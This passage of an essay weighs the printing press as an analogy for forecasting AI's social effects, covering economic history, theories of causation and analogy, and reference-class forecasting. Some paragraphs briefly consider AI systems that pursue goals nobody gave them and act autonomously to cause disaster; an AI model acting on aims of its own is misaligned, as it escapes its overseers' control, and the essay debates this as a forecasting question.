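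Most of the advantage was in ports. Among inland cities, the effect of an early press was small and not statistically significant. Dittmar's explanation is that printers sold merchants' manuals and textbooks of commercial arithmetic, beginning with one published in Treviso in 1478. Readers learned to convert currencies, calculate interest and divide profits, skills that were worth most where ships brought in long-distance trade. Ports were less likely than inland cities to have an early press, so the result isn't just because printers settled by the sea. Dittmar and Seabold later found that cities that printed more business textbooks grew more. If this explanation is right, printing's effect on growth depended on access to trade.

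Economists have found no matching jump in national income or productivity. One reason is that the book trade was tiny. If people spent a thousandth of their income on books, a two-thirds fall in book prices would save them less than 0.1 percent of their income. The economic historian Gregory Clark considers the overall effect too small to measure. Dittmar replies that this ignores what people did with the knowledge they got from books.

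Some of the growth may also have come from drawing people away from other cities. Early modern cities grew mainly by attracting migrants, because more people died in them than were born there. If two towns each have 10,000 people and 1,000 move from the one without a press to the one with a press, the towns' growth rates differ by 20 percentage points, but their total population hasn't changed. Dittmar argues that the presses did not slow other cities' growth, but his comparison alone can't show that.

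War may have canceled out some of the gains. Early printing cities in Germany and the Netherlands grew more slowly than other cities there between 1500 and 1800, and Dittmar points to the religious wars as a reason. He links those wars to printing, because printed works had helped to spread the Reformation. National figures would combine any benefits of the merchants' manuals with any damage from the wars.

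Incomes in northwestern Europe were already rising before Gutenberg. An abstract reproduced in Jayakumar's *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (2025) describes the region's growth after 1700 as continuing a process that began in the fourteenth century. Printing may have helped sustain that process, but it came too late to have started it.

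## Why do historians who share the evidence disagree about the cause?

Gregory Clark and Jeremiah Dittmar disagree about how much printing did for the early modern economy. Clark measures what people spent on books, while Dittmar measures what merchants gained from reading them, so better figures for book sales wouldn't bring them much closer. Historians of printing make at least six choices like this. Anyone who uses printing to forecast the effects of AI makes them too, usually without saying so.

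### The machine, or everything around it

In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, the book historian Sonja Drimmer (2025) examines this common claim word by word, beginning with "printing press". The term could mean pressing marks onto a surface, which people in ancient Mesopotamia already did with carved seals. It could also mean the machine in Mainz, but that could achieve nothing without paper, roads and boats to carry the sheets, and customers who could already read. Drimmer points out that businessmen would hardly have invested so much money in a product with no market.

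Graham (2016), in *The Printing Press as Metaphor*, argues that people use "the printing press", the name of a small object, for a vast social and mechanical system. She compares this with the historian Leo Marx's account of the railway, which consisted of tracks, stations, companies, trained workers and standard time zones as well as an engine. She thinks the vagueness is part of the appeal, because a speaker can compare something with the press without committing to any particular claim about it.

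A broad definition of printing is legitimate, but it limits the causal claims a historian can make. A historian who counts readers as part of printing can't also say that printing caused people to read. But if printing means only the machine, the historian has to explain why the press that opened in Istanbul in 1493 changed so little there. Economists face the same choice when they predict that AI will make workers more productive. If "AI" includes retrained staff and reorganized companies, the prediction is more likely to be right, but much of it is about what managers will do.

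### One revolution or six

*Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026) takes its title from a question people in Silicon Valley ask Ada Palmer, whether we are so special that we have had six such revolutions, ten years apart. She answers that we are having only one, the computer revolution. She sees the personal computer, the internet, the cell phone, social media and generative AI as successive effects of that change, as pamphlets and newspapers were successive effects of the printing press.

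Any argument from timing depends heavily on the starting date. The first mass-market personal computers went on sale in 1977, so 2026 is 49 years into Palmer's revolution. Forty-nine years after Gutenberg's Bible was 1504, before Luther was known outside Saxony. If we count from ChatGPT instead, the equivalent year is 1459, when printing had barely spread beyond Mainz. If we count from the electronic computers of the 1940s, we reach the 1530s, when the Reformation was well under way.

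Palmer herself drew the boundary differently in *We are an information revolution species* (2023), which describes one information revolution that has lasted twenty generations and includes paper, woodblocks, the press, radio and AI. In that version, printing and AI belong to the same process, so they aren't separate cases to compare. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also group AI models with writing, print and internet search, as ways of using information that other people have gathered. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, groups AI in several ways, treating it as a continuation of fifty years of computing but comparing its risks with those of nuclear technology and its economic effects with those of the Industrial Revolution.

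Evidence can show that one invention depended on another, but people have to decide for themselves how much dependence makes the two a single technology, and then apply that decision consistently. Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale is inconsistent because it counts five centuries of printing as one technology but ranks the internet separately, and forecasters then rate AI on its own. If Silver treated computing as he treats printing, the internet and AI would share one score, at least as high as either gets alone.

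### What did the press "democratize"?

Drimmer notes that to democratize something strictly means to give more people political power, whereas people who repeat the slogan usually mean that more people could afford books. She doesn't think wider ownership of a product is democratic in itself, and says some violent products have the opposite effect. She also objects to treating printed words as knowledge, because much of what printers sold was rubbish and people learn a great deal without books, as she did when she learned to rollerblade.

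Historians could agree on the same facts and still argue about whether printing had democratized anything by 1600, because the answer depends on whether they look at access to books, literacy or political power. Print made books far more common within fifty years, but two centuries after Paris got its first press, most French men still couldn't sign the marriage register. French commoners didn't form a national assembly until 1789.

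Predictions that AI will democratize something have the same problem. "Democratize" could mean that more people use an AI model, learn from it, or gain some control over the company that owns it. Users are easy to count, but their number is evidence only about the first. Drimmer complains that people who compare AI with the press rarely name a concrete result.

### How long to wait

Studying printing over a longer period captures more of its later effects, but some of those effects may come from a different machine. The journalism scholar Jeff Jarvis, whose views the World Economic Forum (2024) reports, points out that the press changed over its 500 years and that steam power vastly increased its output in the nineteenth century. Cowen counts *Mein Kampf* among printing's harms, but that book was printed on powered presses in a country where nearly everyone had been to school, so Gutenberg's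 press was at most a distant cause of the harm.

AI forecasters disagree about what period to consider, too. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that debates about whether AI will transform society depend largely on people's views of history, including how far back and how far ahead they think it reasonable to look. The economist Daron Acemoglu chose to estimate AI's economic impact over only ten years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to merge with machines in the 2040s, begins his trend at the Big Bang. More than a century ago, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling of coal production as a guide to progress in general and concluded that the rate of progress would approach infinity by 2025.

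Fisher and Severini say that such questions can't be settled by scientific proof. That is true of how far ahead people should care about, but less true of the forecasts they make once they have decided. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, thinks growth usually levels off in an S-shaped curve. In 2005, he fitted such a curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to stop at about 72 percent. In the United States, it has reached about 92 percent. Modis had called his figure notional, but because he gave a number, we can tell it was wrong.

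### No press, or a late one

"What if there had been no printing?" can mean that nobody ever invented it, or that somebody invented it later. Suppose the first printed Bible had come out in 1505 and the trade had then grown at its real pace. In 1517 it would have been where it was in 1467, with no presses in Venice, Paris or London and at most a few hundred editions. Luther would have been in much the same position as Jan Hus. But Newton would still have published the *Principia* 182 years after the first printed Bible, rather than 232, and he might have had nearly all the books he needed. A fifty-year delay could therefore have changed the Reformation a great deal and science only a little, whereas a world with no printing at all would probably have changed both.

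In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave a reason to take the delay more seriously. He thinks many inventions have a window of time in which they are likely to appear. Researchers understood the basic method for training neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make it useful. But once computing was cheap, any graduate student could have found the method, so it was unlikely to come much later than it did. By 1450, Europeans had paper, screw presses, skilled metalworkers and a growing demand for books, so if Gutenberg had failed, somebody else would probably have succeeded within a few decades.

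Cowen argues that anyone replaying history would choose to have the press. He compares having printing with never having it, but people who want to slow AI down are mostly proposing a delay. The value of printing over five centuries is very little evidence of how much people would have lost if it had been delayed by ten or fifty years.

### A short circuit, a fire and a Reformation

People who agree on the technology, outcome, period and counterfactual can still disagree about what "cause" means. *Causes and Conditions*, by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), begins with a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house down. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Together these conditions were enough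 to start a fire, but the others would not have been enough without the short circuit.

Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition: an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a set of conditions that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient. In symbols, an outcome P happens exactly when

(A and X) or Y

where A is the supposed cause, X is everything else in its set, and Y is every other way of producing P. Neither A nor X is enough alone. On Mackie's account, to say that A caused P is usually to claim that A has this role, that A and X were both present, and that no Y was.

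The claim that printing caused the Reformation in Germany can mean that the press helped produce a lasting breakaway church together with other conditions, which wouldn't have been enough without it. Those conditions might include a prince willing to protect a heretic, an emperor busy with the Ottomans, and enough preachers to spread the message. Italy had presses and no schism, but that doesn't refute the claim, because Italy lacked some of these conditions. Bohemia doesn't refute it either, because Hus's followers defending their church by force without the press only shows that there was another route. To refute the claim, a historian would have to show that the other conditions were enough without the press, so that Luther could have founded a lasting church with handwritten sermons and Frederick's protection. Even if Febvre and Martin are right that the Reformation wasn't the child of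 the press, the press could still be one of its causes.

One drawback of this test is that Frederick's protection and paper also pass it. Mackie answers that every causal question has a background, which he calls a causal field, and that a cause has to make a difference within it. A dose of radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now when he didn't before, but not why he has it and his colleagues don't, if they all received the same dose. Two historians could likewise agree on every fact and name different causes, if one asks why Luther's movement spread further than Hus's and the other asks why it succeeded in Germany and failed in Italy. The press can answer the first question, because Hus had none, but not the second, because Germany and Italy both had presses.

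Mackie's definition also doesn't measure how much more likely printing made the Reformation, which is what a forecaster would most like to know.

Mackie's definition also lets in some false causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) describes one that Mackie discussed. Factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London go home. With suitable background conditions, the hooters meet his definition, although silencing them wouldn't keep anyone in London at work. The press would be a false cause in the same way if growing towns both attracted printers and made people ready for reform. Only evidence can rule this out, and Rubin tried to do so using distance from Mainz.

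### Great forces and human choices

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and pushes society in directions nobody chose. Few scholars accept the label. Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, noticed that researchers' methods tended to predict their conclusions. Those who studied individual decisions concluded that people were in control, while those who studied trends over centuries concluded that no one was. He thinks both can be right at the scale they study. The Venetian councillors' decision not to renew a printing monopoly mattered a great deal to Venice, but it probably made little difference to how many books Europeans printed over the next three hundred years.

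Palmer accepts that large forces are an important tool for historians, but she objects that a history made only of such forces erases human choice as thoroughly as the old histories of great men did. The novelist Ken Liu, talking with her, adds that inevitability is a convenient excuse for people with power, who can claim to be acting for history. Fisher and Severini warn that if companies and governments believe human-level AI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, which makes it more likely. These are good reasons to be suspicious of people who call a technology inevitable, but none of them shows that it isn't. Dafoe replies that people who want to change the course of history need to know where their efforts will meet resistance, so they can work where they have a chance.

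He also argues that societies may refuse a useful technology until rivals who adopted it threaten them. His main example is Japan, which restricted firearms and kept most foreigners out for some two hundred years, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and their commander demanded trade. The Ottomans are a good test of this argument, because they took up guns long before they licensed a Turkish press, and in the meantime they conquered much of Hungary and twice besieged Vienna. Military competition seems to have forced them to adopt guns but not printing, so printing is a poor example of a technology that nobody could refuse.

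### Which disputes could evidence settle?

| Question | What it would take to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did more French people learn to read after printing arrived? | Data, such as signatures on marriage registers |
| Did pamphlets or returning students do more to turn German cities Protestant? | Data on both for the same cities |
| Are printers' guilds part of "printing"? | A definition |
| Is generative AI a new technology or a stage of computing? | A definition |
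| Did the press or Frederick's protection cause Luther's success? | A choice of comparison, then data |
| Would the western Church have split without printing? | A Europe without printing, which nobody can observe |

Some questions need both data and a definition of "cause". Suppose researchers found that in one city, either the pamphlets or the returning students would have been enough to bring in the Reformation without the other. We would know what happened but still have to decide which to call the cause. Mackie compares such cases to a man shot through the heart by two bullets at once. He thinks ordinary usage gives no clear answer and that we are free to make a rule.

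The question about the western Church is different because it has a true answer that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words, once we specify what counts as a split and by what date. Historians have argued about it for so long without agreeing that it is easy to mistake for a matter of definition. Nobody can look the answer up, so a historian can at most give a probability and say what evidence would change it.

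## Is AI similar to printing in the ways the predictions need?

Even if historians agreed that the western Church would have stayed whole without printing, a forecaster would still need a reason to expect AI to have a similar effect on today's authorities. The press and AI have plenty in common but also differ in obvious ways, and it is hard to work out which of these similarities and differences affect the prediction.

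### Across the rows and down the columns

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains them with a two-column table, and the table below uses the same format for a prediction about AI.

| | Printing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Made text much cheaper | Makes text much cheaper |
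| Known similarity | Spread quickly across Europe | Spread quickly across the world |
| Predicted similarity | Helped to split the western Church | May help to split today's authorities |

The horizontal relations, across each row, are similarities between the two cases. The vertical relations, down each column, connect the features within one case. In the printing column, they include the steps by which cheap text helped split the Church. People who argue from printing tend to describe the similarities and say little about how the features within each case are connected.

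Hesse thought that in a good analogical argument, the vertical relations have to be causal and the target must not turn out to lack anything essential to them. For example, physicists used to model heat on the flow of a fluid. Hesse thought they had to give up the analogy when they found that heat isn't conserved as it flows, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

Her causal condition is a little too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its color, crooked path and smell of sulfur. Pointed metal attracted electricity, so he predicted that it would attract lightning too. His argument was good and his prediction was right, even though he knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties with attraction to pointed metal.

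The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two tests that allow for such cases. First, the known similarities must have a clear connection to the predicted one in the source case, such as a cause, a strong correlation or even a mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to break it. For the woman planning her kitchen, the comparison with her neighbor passes the first test, because rotten floorboards clearly delayed the neighbor's builder, but fails the second, because her own floor is concrete.

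Counting similarities cannot replace these tests. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. This argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though ancient Mars was warmer and so less like Antarctica. Cold makes life harder, so being cold like Antarctica is no reason to expect life.

John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each analogy depends on facts about the particular case. For example, Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from spots of light because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. If Norton is right, we can't use a checklist to decide whether printing is a good guide to AI. Bartha's tests are still useful for finding out which facts about AI we need.

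An analogy can also make an idea worth investigating without making it likely. In 1785, Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and thought it "not unreasonable" that they might have inhabitants. Jedlička, who calls his historical analogies heuristics, needs them to provide little more than a reason to investigate, but Cowen needs much more from his because he wants people to act on them.

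### "Another Munich"

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich found that irrelevant resemblances can change people's judgments. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They rated players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional in the same position. He also asked 42 political science students how to resolve an imaginary international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to past events influenced their recommendations. The groups were small and the cases were invented, so the experiments don't show how much such resemblances affect real decisions.

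Drawing on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argued in *Analogies at War* that three analogies can account for America's choices in Vietnam: the Korean War, the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu, and Munich, where in 1938 the British prime minister let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. While deciding whether to send a large force, President Lyndon Johnson wrote himself a note that began "To give in = another Munich." His old friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly warned him that the comparison was wrong (Khong, 2021, *Beware of Munich*).

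Some officials may have used the comparison only to defend a decision they had already made. Khong thinks they also reasoned with it, and that leaders often choose analogies by "superficial similarities" (quoted from his book in Hornstein's *Afghanistanization*, 2021). He thinks the Munich analogy appeals to people partly because it assumes Hitler would have stopped if Britain had stood firm. Nobody can check this, just as nobody can check what Europe would have been like without printing.

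People can also draw opposite lessons from the same event. According to Hornstein, some Americans concluded from Vietnam that their country should stay out of such wars, and others that it should have used overwhelming force from the start. She argues that the Obama administration applied both lessons in Afghanistan, first sending more troops and then trying to leave. Similarly, Hawley draws a lesson about liberty from printing, and Harari draws one about witch-hunting.

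Khong writes that historical analogies have generally led policymakers astray. The record may look this bad partly because scholars pay more attention to decisions that went badly. It is also hard to know whether policymakers would have done better without analogies.

Lessons from history seem to have little effect on ordinary people's predictions. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) reports four experiments. In two of them, participants read that the Second World War came partly from harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919, or partly from appeasement at Munich. They then read an invented news article in which the United States took either a hard or a soft line with Iran, and predicted what Iran would do. Someone applying the lesson of Versailles should be more pessimistic after a hard line, and someone applying the lesson of Munich should be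 more pessimistic after a soft one. Across the four experiments, the lessons moved predictions by only 0.08 standard deviations. The effect was 0.24 for participants whose knowledge of the current situation was one standard deviation below average.

Nobody knows much about how AI will affect society, so a comparison with printing might influence people more than one about Iran did, though none of these experiments tested that.

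Analogies seem to help a leader win approval. For *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, the political scientists Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) surveyed 4,444 Americans about invented foreign policy decisions. When the president justified a decision with a historical analogy, approval of the chosen strategy rose by 7.4 percentage points. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked about as well. A politician could therefore reasonably use an apt comparison with the press to win support for an AI policy, but a poor comparison might work too.

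### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks people should mostly stop using analogies to argue about its risks. Writers have compared AI with aliens, engineered viruses, human evolution and a baby chimpanzee that grows up to attack its keeper. Barnett complains that they choose these comparisons for the picture they create, and asks why they use a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a friendly creature could become dangerous, but not how likely that is with AI. He worries that people mistake these images for models of AI.

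He accepts analogies for explaining an idea, and as cases in a reference class as long as the forecaster looks for all the relevant cases instead of just the most striking ones. Otherwise he wants direct arguments about how AI systems work.

Some critics replied that nobody can think about an unfamiliar subject without comparing it to a familiar one. Barnett himself had described future AIs as born into our society and offering friendship to millions of people, which made one critic think of children. Barnett answered that he had labeled this passage a picture, not an argument. Other critics thought an explicit comparison is easier to examine than a phrase like "straightforward extrapolation", which can hide just as many assumptions.

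Another reply was that a comparison can be judged only by the point it supports. A physics textbook can compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string, even though a field can't be used to tie up a parcel. This fits Bartha's view that a difference matters only if it breaks the connection the argument depends on.

The critics are right that giving up analogies would be impractical, but this doesn't answer Barnett's complaint about how people select them. A speaker can choose the printing press to make AI sound hopeful or the atom bomb to make it sound frightening. To show that choosing the press wasn't arbitrary, the speaker has to explain how it produced its effects and why AI would work the same way.

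### What does a press do by itself?

Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, propose making such comparisons more exact by asking where in human life a technology acts, by what principle it organizes its material, and what physical or computational process carries this out. The telegraph shows why the place matters. It led to short factual dispatches in newspapers but helped to create modern financial speculation in commodity markets, so "AI is like the telegraph" could refer to either effect.

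They then distinguish between structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism itself, and contingent ones, which depend on institutions and human choices. They class the split in the Church as contingent, because it also required translations into everyday languages and protection by local princes. The structural consequence they give is the ability to produce "thousands of perfectly identical texts", which they say permanently eliminated the errors of hand-copying.

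Johns would dispute this, and even Eisenstein didn't think early printed copies were perfectly identical. The press by itself had a more modest effect, usually making copies of one edition more alike than handwritten copies of a text were.

The same distinction is hard to draw for AI. A library catalog points to a book, so a reader can see where a claim comes from. A language model breaks its training texts into fragments of words and generates a probable sequence, which normally can't be traced to one source. Claims from a scientific journal and a chat forum can come out in the same confident prose. Qadri and colleagues consider this loss of provenance structural. They think having a chatbot look up documents before answering only partly fixes the problem, because the reader still gets the chatbot's rewritten version.

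They accept that the boundary is debatable. People may be unable to see how an AI system reached an answer because of the way such systems work, or because companies haven't published their training data or invested enough in understanding their models. If the second explanation is right, the problem is at least partly contingent.

The difference matters to forecasters because a structural effect should appear wherever people use the technology, whereas a contingent one appears only under certain conditions. A contingent effect can still be likely. The split in the Church, for example, happened even though it depended on princes and translators.

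### Cheap copies and cheap writing

The prediction that AI will spread falsehood, as the press did, depends on false text becoming cheaper to produce. The press made both true and false books cheaper to copy, but barely changed the cost of writing or checking them. Digital text already costs almost nothing to copy. AI mainly changes the cost of writing it, and perhaps of checking it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reliable article and a false one each take an hour to write, but the reliable one also takes nine hours to check and nobody checks the false one.

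| | Reliable article | False article | How many times more work the reliable one takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 hours | 1 hour | 10 |
| AI makes writing ten times faster | 9.1 hours | 0.1 hours | 91 |
| AI makes writing and checking ten times faster | 1 hour | 0.1 hours | 10 |

If AI speeds up only the writing, liars gain much more than honest authors. If it speeds up checking as much, the balance returns to where it was, and if it speeds up checking even more, honest authors gain. We can't predict which will happen from the history of printing, because the press sped up neither writing nor checking.

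The answer probably varies by subject. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language, but someone may still have to find documents and talk to witnesses to check what a politician did twenty years ago.

AI also changes how people correct mistakes. Erasmus could publish a list of errors because his readers owned nearly the same book. A chatbot may give two people different answers to the same question, so no single list of errors works for everybody. But the company that runs the chatbot can correct a fault for all its users, while a printer couldn't change books he had already sold.

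Farrell and colleagues said false answers are endemic in large models because the models have no conception of truth and falsity, though developers could reduce the problem. They pointed out that print acquired editors, peer review and libel laws only after long effort by people inside and outside the trade. This history supports Harari's case for institutions that correct errors.

The printing analogy gives some reason to expect that AI will increase the amount of false text, and a better reason to build ways of catching it. It doesn't support the stronger prediction that people will believe more falsehoods, because nobody has measured whether printing had that effect.

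### Many printers, a few AI companies

The argument that AI will divide authority as the press divided the Church relies on a fairly well supported claim about the press. Luther's printers worked in many cities under different rulers, and the emperor and the pope had no practical way to stop them all.

A few companies own the strongest AI models. Farrell and colleagues worry that this centralized ownership will let the owners take the benefits at other people's expense. It also makes control easier, because a government that wanted to suppress an idea could pressure a few companies to change what their chatbots tell millions of people. This is a critical difference from printing, though it may not be permanent. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with the right hardware can run and modify the models. If those models remain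 nearly as capable as the best ones, AI will be more like printing in this respect.

Authorities also have less control over publishing left to lose than they did when printing arrived. By the time chatbots appeared, nearly anyone could already publish on the internet. Farrell and colleagues date the major change to around 2000, when people had converted most text, pictures and film into digital form, which they could copy endlessly and send instantly. The internet may therefore be a better match than AI for printing's effect on control over publishing. No modern institution has the medieval Church's sole authority over doctrine across half a continent, either. A country with several competing authorities is more like China around 1600, where cheap books didn't cause a schism.

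AI might even have the opposite effect. Large models tend to be most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, so Farrell and colleagues think they could make culture more uniform. They add that designers might prevent this by having models with different perspectives debate each other. Qadri and colleagues worry that a single smooth answer hides how much its sources disagreed and makes them seem to agree.

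The investor Daniel Gross also thinks chatbots reverse what printing did. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Gross on the printing press and GPT*, he says that a book spreads ideas and convinces people to do things, while a chatbot is a kind of "anti-book" that summarizes ideas. When a chatbot shows people how their beliefs connect, they may realize they have been following something like a religion. He calls this "a kind of Reformation in reverse".

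Gross is right that a printer sends one text to many readers, while a chatbot condenses many texts for one reader. But printers also sold summaries, including the *Encyclopédie* and a summary of Bible history that was the fifth most popular title in the Neuchâtel publisher's sales. It is also unclear why a summary should make people question their beliefs. It could expose the assumptions behind an ideology, or it could hide the disagreements that would have made a reader doubt it, as Qadri and colleagues fear. We can't predict which effect chatbots will have from the difference Gross identifies.

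### Ten coin tosses

Cowen's claim that nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects needs an explanation of why nobody could foresee those of printing. Plausibly, it was because the effects depended on many later inventions and choices. To predict the Reformation in 1455, someone would have had to foresee cheap pamphlets, the quarrel over indulgences, Luther, a prince willing to protect him, and much else. With ten such steps and an even chance of guessing each one, a forecaster would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts.

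AI's effects on society will also depend on many later choices, so this explanation passes Bartha's second test quite well. But the explanation applies mainly to detailed stories. A broad outcome can come about in several ways, so a forecaster doesn't have to guess every step. The early printer who boasted that a press could outdo a scribe's yearly output in a day had good reason to expect far more books. He might also have guessed, without knowing anything about Luther, that rulers would find it harder to destroy every copy of a book.

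AI may also differ from printing in a critical way. Every harm that came from a printed book required a person who wanted to write it and others who acted on it. An AI system that could make plans and carry them out by itself might cause a disaster in fewer steps, without generations of human choices in between. In that case, the history of printing would be weak evidence that the danger is unforeseeable, so Cowen's argument depends on whether AI can act by itself in this way.

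### A card catalog or an agent?

Farrell and colleagues argued in March 2025 that large models belong in the same category as print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, and that treating them as intelligent agents is a mistake. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters it was trained on. People see an agent because they are used to learning from characters in stories, and the paper calls chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. It predicts that using more data and computing power with the same designs ("scaling") won't turn these models into agents.

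Cosma Shalizi, one of the four, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as writing, printing and sound recording did. Shalizi (2025) describes language models more as "a new form of information retrieval" than as minds.

They kept this view as the models improved. According to New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell accepted in August 2025 that models had improved on various measures, but said that even Sam Altman had begun to play down talk of artificial general intelligence. In May 2026, Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* still called it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

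Harari and Mowshowitz disagree with them on this point. Harari argues that AI can write and choose books itself, and Mowshowitz argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could pursue its own goals.

A mathematical result from October 2026 provides a partial test. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as solving some of the hardest known problems exactly. He also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

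If "information retrieval" means finding what people already know, it doesn't describe how this system produced the proof, because nobody had written the proof before. A mathematician could use a library catalog to find every relevant paper and still be unable to prove the conjecture.

Farrell and his colleagues have a reasonable defense. They wrote in 2025 that large models might find patterns that no individual person can see, and that science could benefit. They could also say that the system combined pieces of mathematics that people had already published. That may be true, but human mathematicians also build on published work, and we still credit them with new results. If combining old ideas can produce a completely new construction, we can't infer much about a model's limits from the fact that it learned from human writing. They could also say that a system built to prove theorems is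 more than a large model, but then their argument would apply to less of today's AI.

The proof supports Harari's point that AI, unlike a press, can produce new work. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will pursue aims that nobody gave them, which is what Mowshowitz's fear depends on. People had posed the conjecture more than twenty years earlier, and finding a way to prove it doesn't show that the system wanted anything for itself.

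Even if AI is a social technology, it could still do great harm without anyone intending it. Markets and bureaucracies are on the cultural-technology list too, and they regularly produce results that nobody chose. A market can close a town's only factory although no buyer or seller wanted that. Farrell and colleagues give the example of the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks had reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the trouble was building up. Markets and bureaucracies are better source cases than printing for that kind of danger, because a press only prints the pages that somebody has set.

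## What would make past technologies a useful reference class for AI?

Someone who doubts that any single precedent fits AI could collect several into a reference class and count how often each outcome followed. This method works well for budgeting roads and railways, but people who apply it to technologies that changed whole societies can often get the answer they want by choosing which cases to include.

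### A sick Englishman in Madeira

The Victorian logician John Venn explained the reference class problem with an invented medical case. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so his doctor would predict that he'd probably get worse there using the first statistic, but probably get better using the second. Both statistics can be correct, so the doctor still doesn't know whether to send him.

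In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be consumptive Englishmen in Madeira. But if the doctor has heard of only three, two of whom recovered, he has learned very little. If he narrows the class further, to men of Smith's age and habits, it may include only Smith.

Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief still has to decide which facts about Smith the belief should depend on. Hájek's answer is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that Smith has one chance of recovering given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive. That removes the contradiction, but the doctor still has to choose which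 chance to act on.

AI also belongs to many classes, as a communication technology, a labor-saving machine, a product of a few large companies and perhaps a new kind of mind. The narrowest class, machines that can do most intellectual work, has no past members. A forecaster has to ignore some features of AI to find any past cases, and people disagree about which features are safe to ignore.

### Why the method works for roads

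*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He realized about 40 percent of them had given up, and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

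Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo called the team's guesses the inside view and the record of similar teams the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. The planner finds a class of similar completed projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Of the 172 road projects Flyvbjerg used, four-fifths went over budget by no more than 32 percent, so a planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending should add 32 percent to the budget.

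| Risk of overspending | Add to a road budget | Add to a rail budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

In 2004, consultants used the rail figures to check the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent to allow for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The consultants calculated that the city would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80 percent chance.

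A forecaster can use this method without knowing why roads go over budget, as long as the same causes still apply. Many roads have been completed, they resemble each other, and each has a budget from before construction and a final bill. Leaving out ten of the 172 roads would hardly change the answer.

Flyvbjerg accepts that the right class is harder to choose when a project introduces an unfamiliar technology, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. The difficulty is already clear in his British figures, where the recommended addition for computer systems is anywhere from 10 to 200 percent, with no distribution to show which part of that range is likely. A forecaster who wants to know how AI will affect society has only a handful of technologies spread over five centuries, and historians don't agree on the overall effect of any of them.

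### How AI debaters trade reference classes

Cowen and Alexander disagree over whether AI belongs with printing and fire or with more intelligent species. As is typical of such disputes, neither can show that his own class is the right one. The same problem arises with trends. Fisher and Severini describe people who extrapolate the exponential growth of computing power to technology in general. Critics of this view can also extrapolate from real data, since a 2020 economics paper found that the productivity of research was halving about every 13 years.

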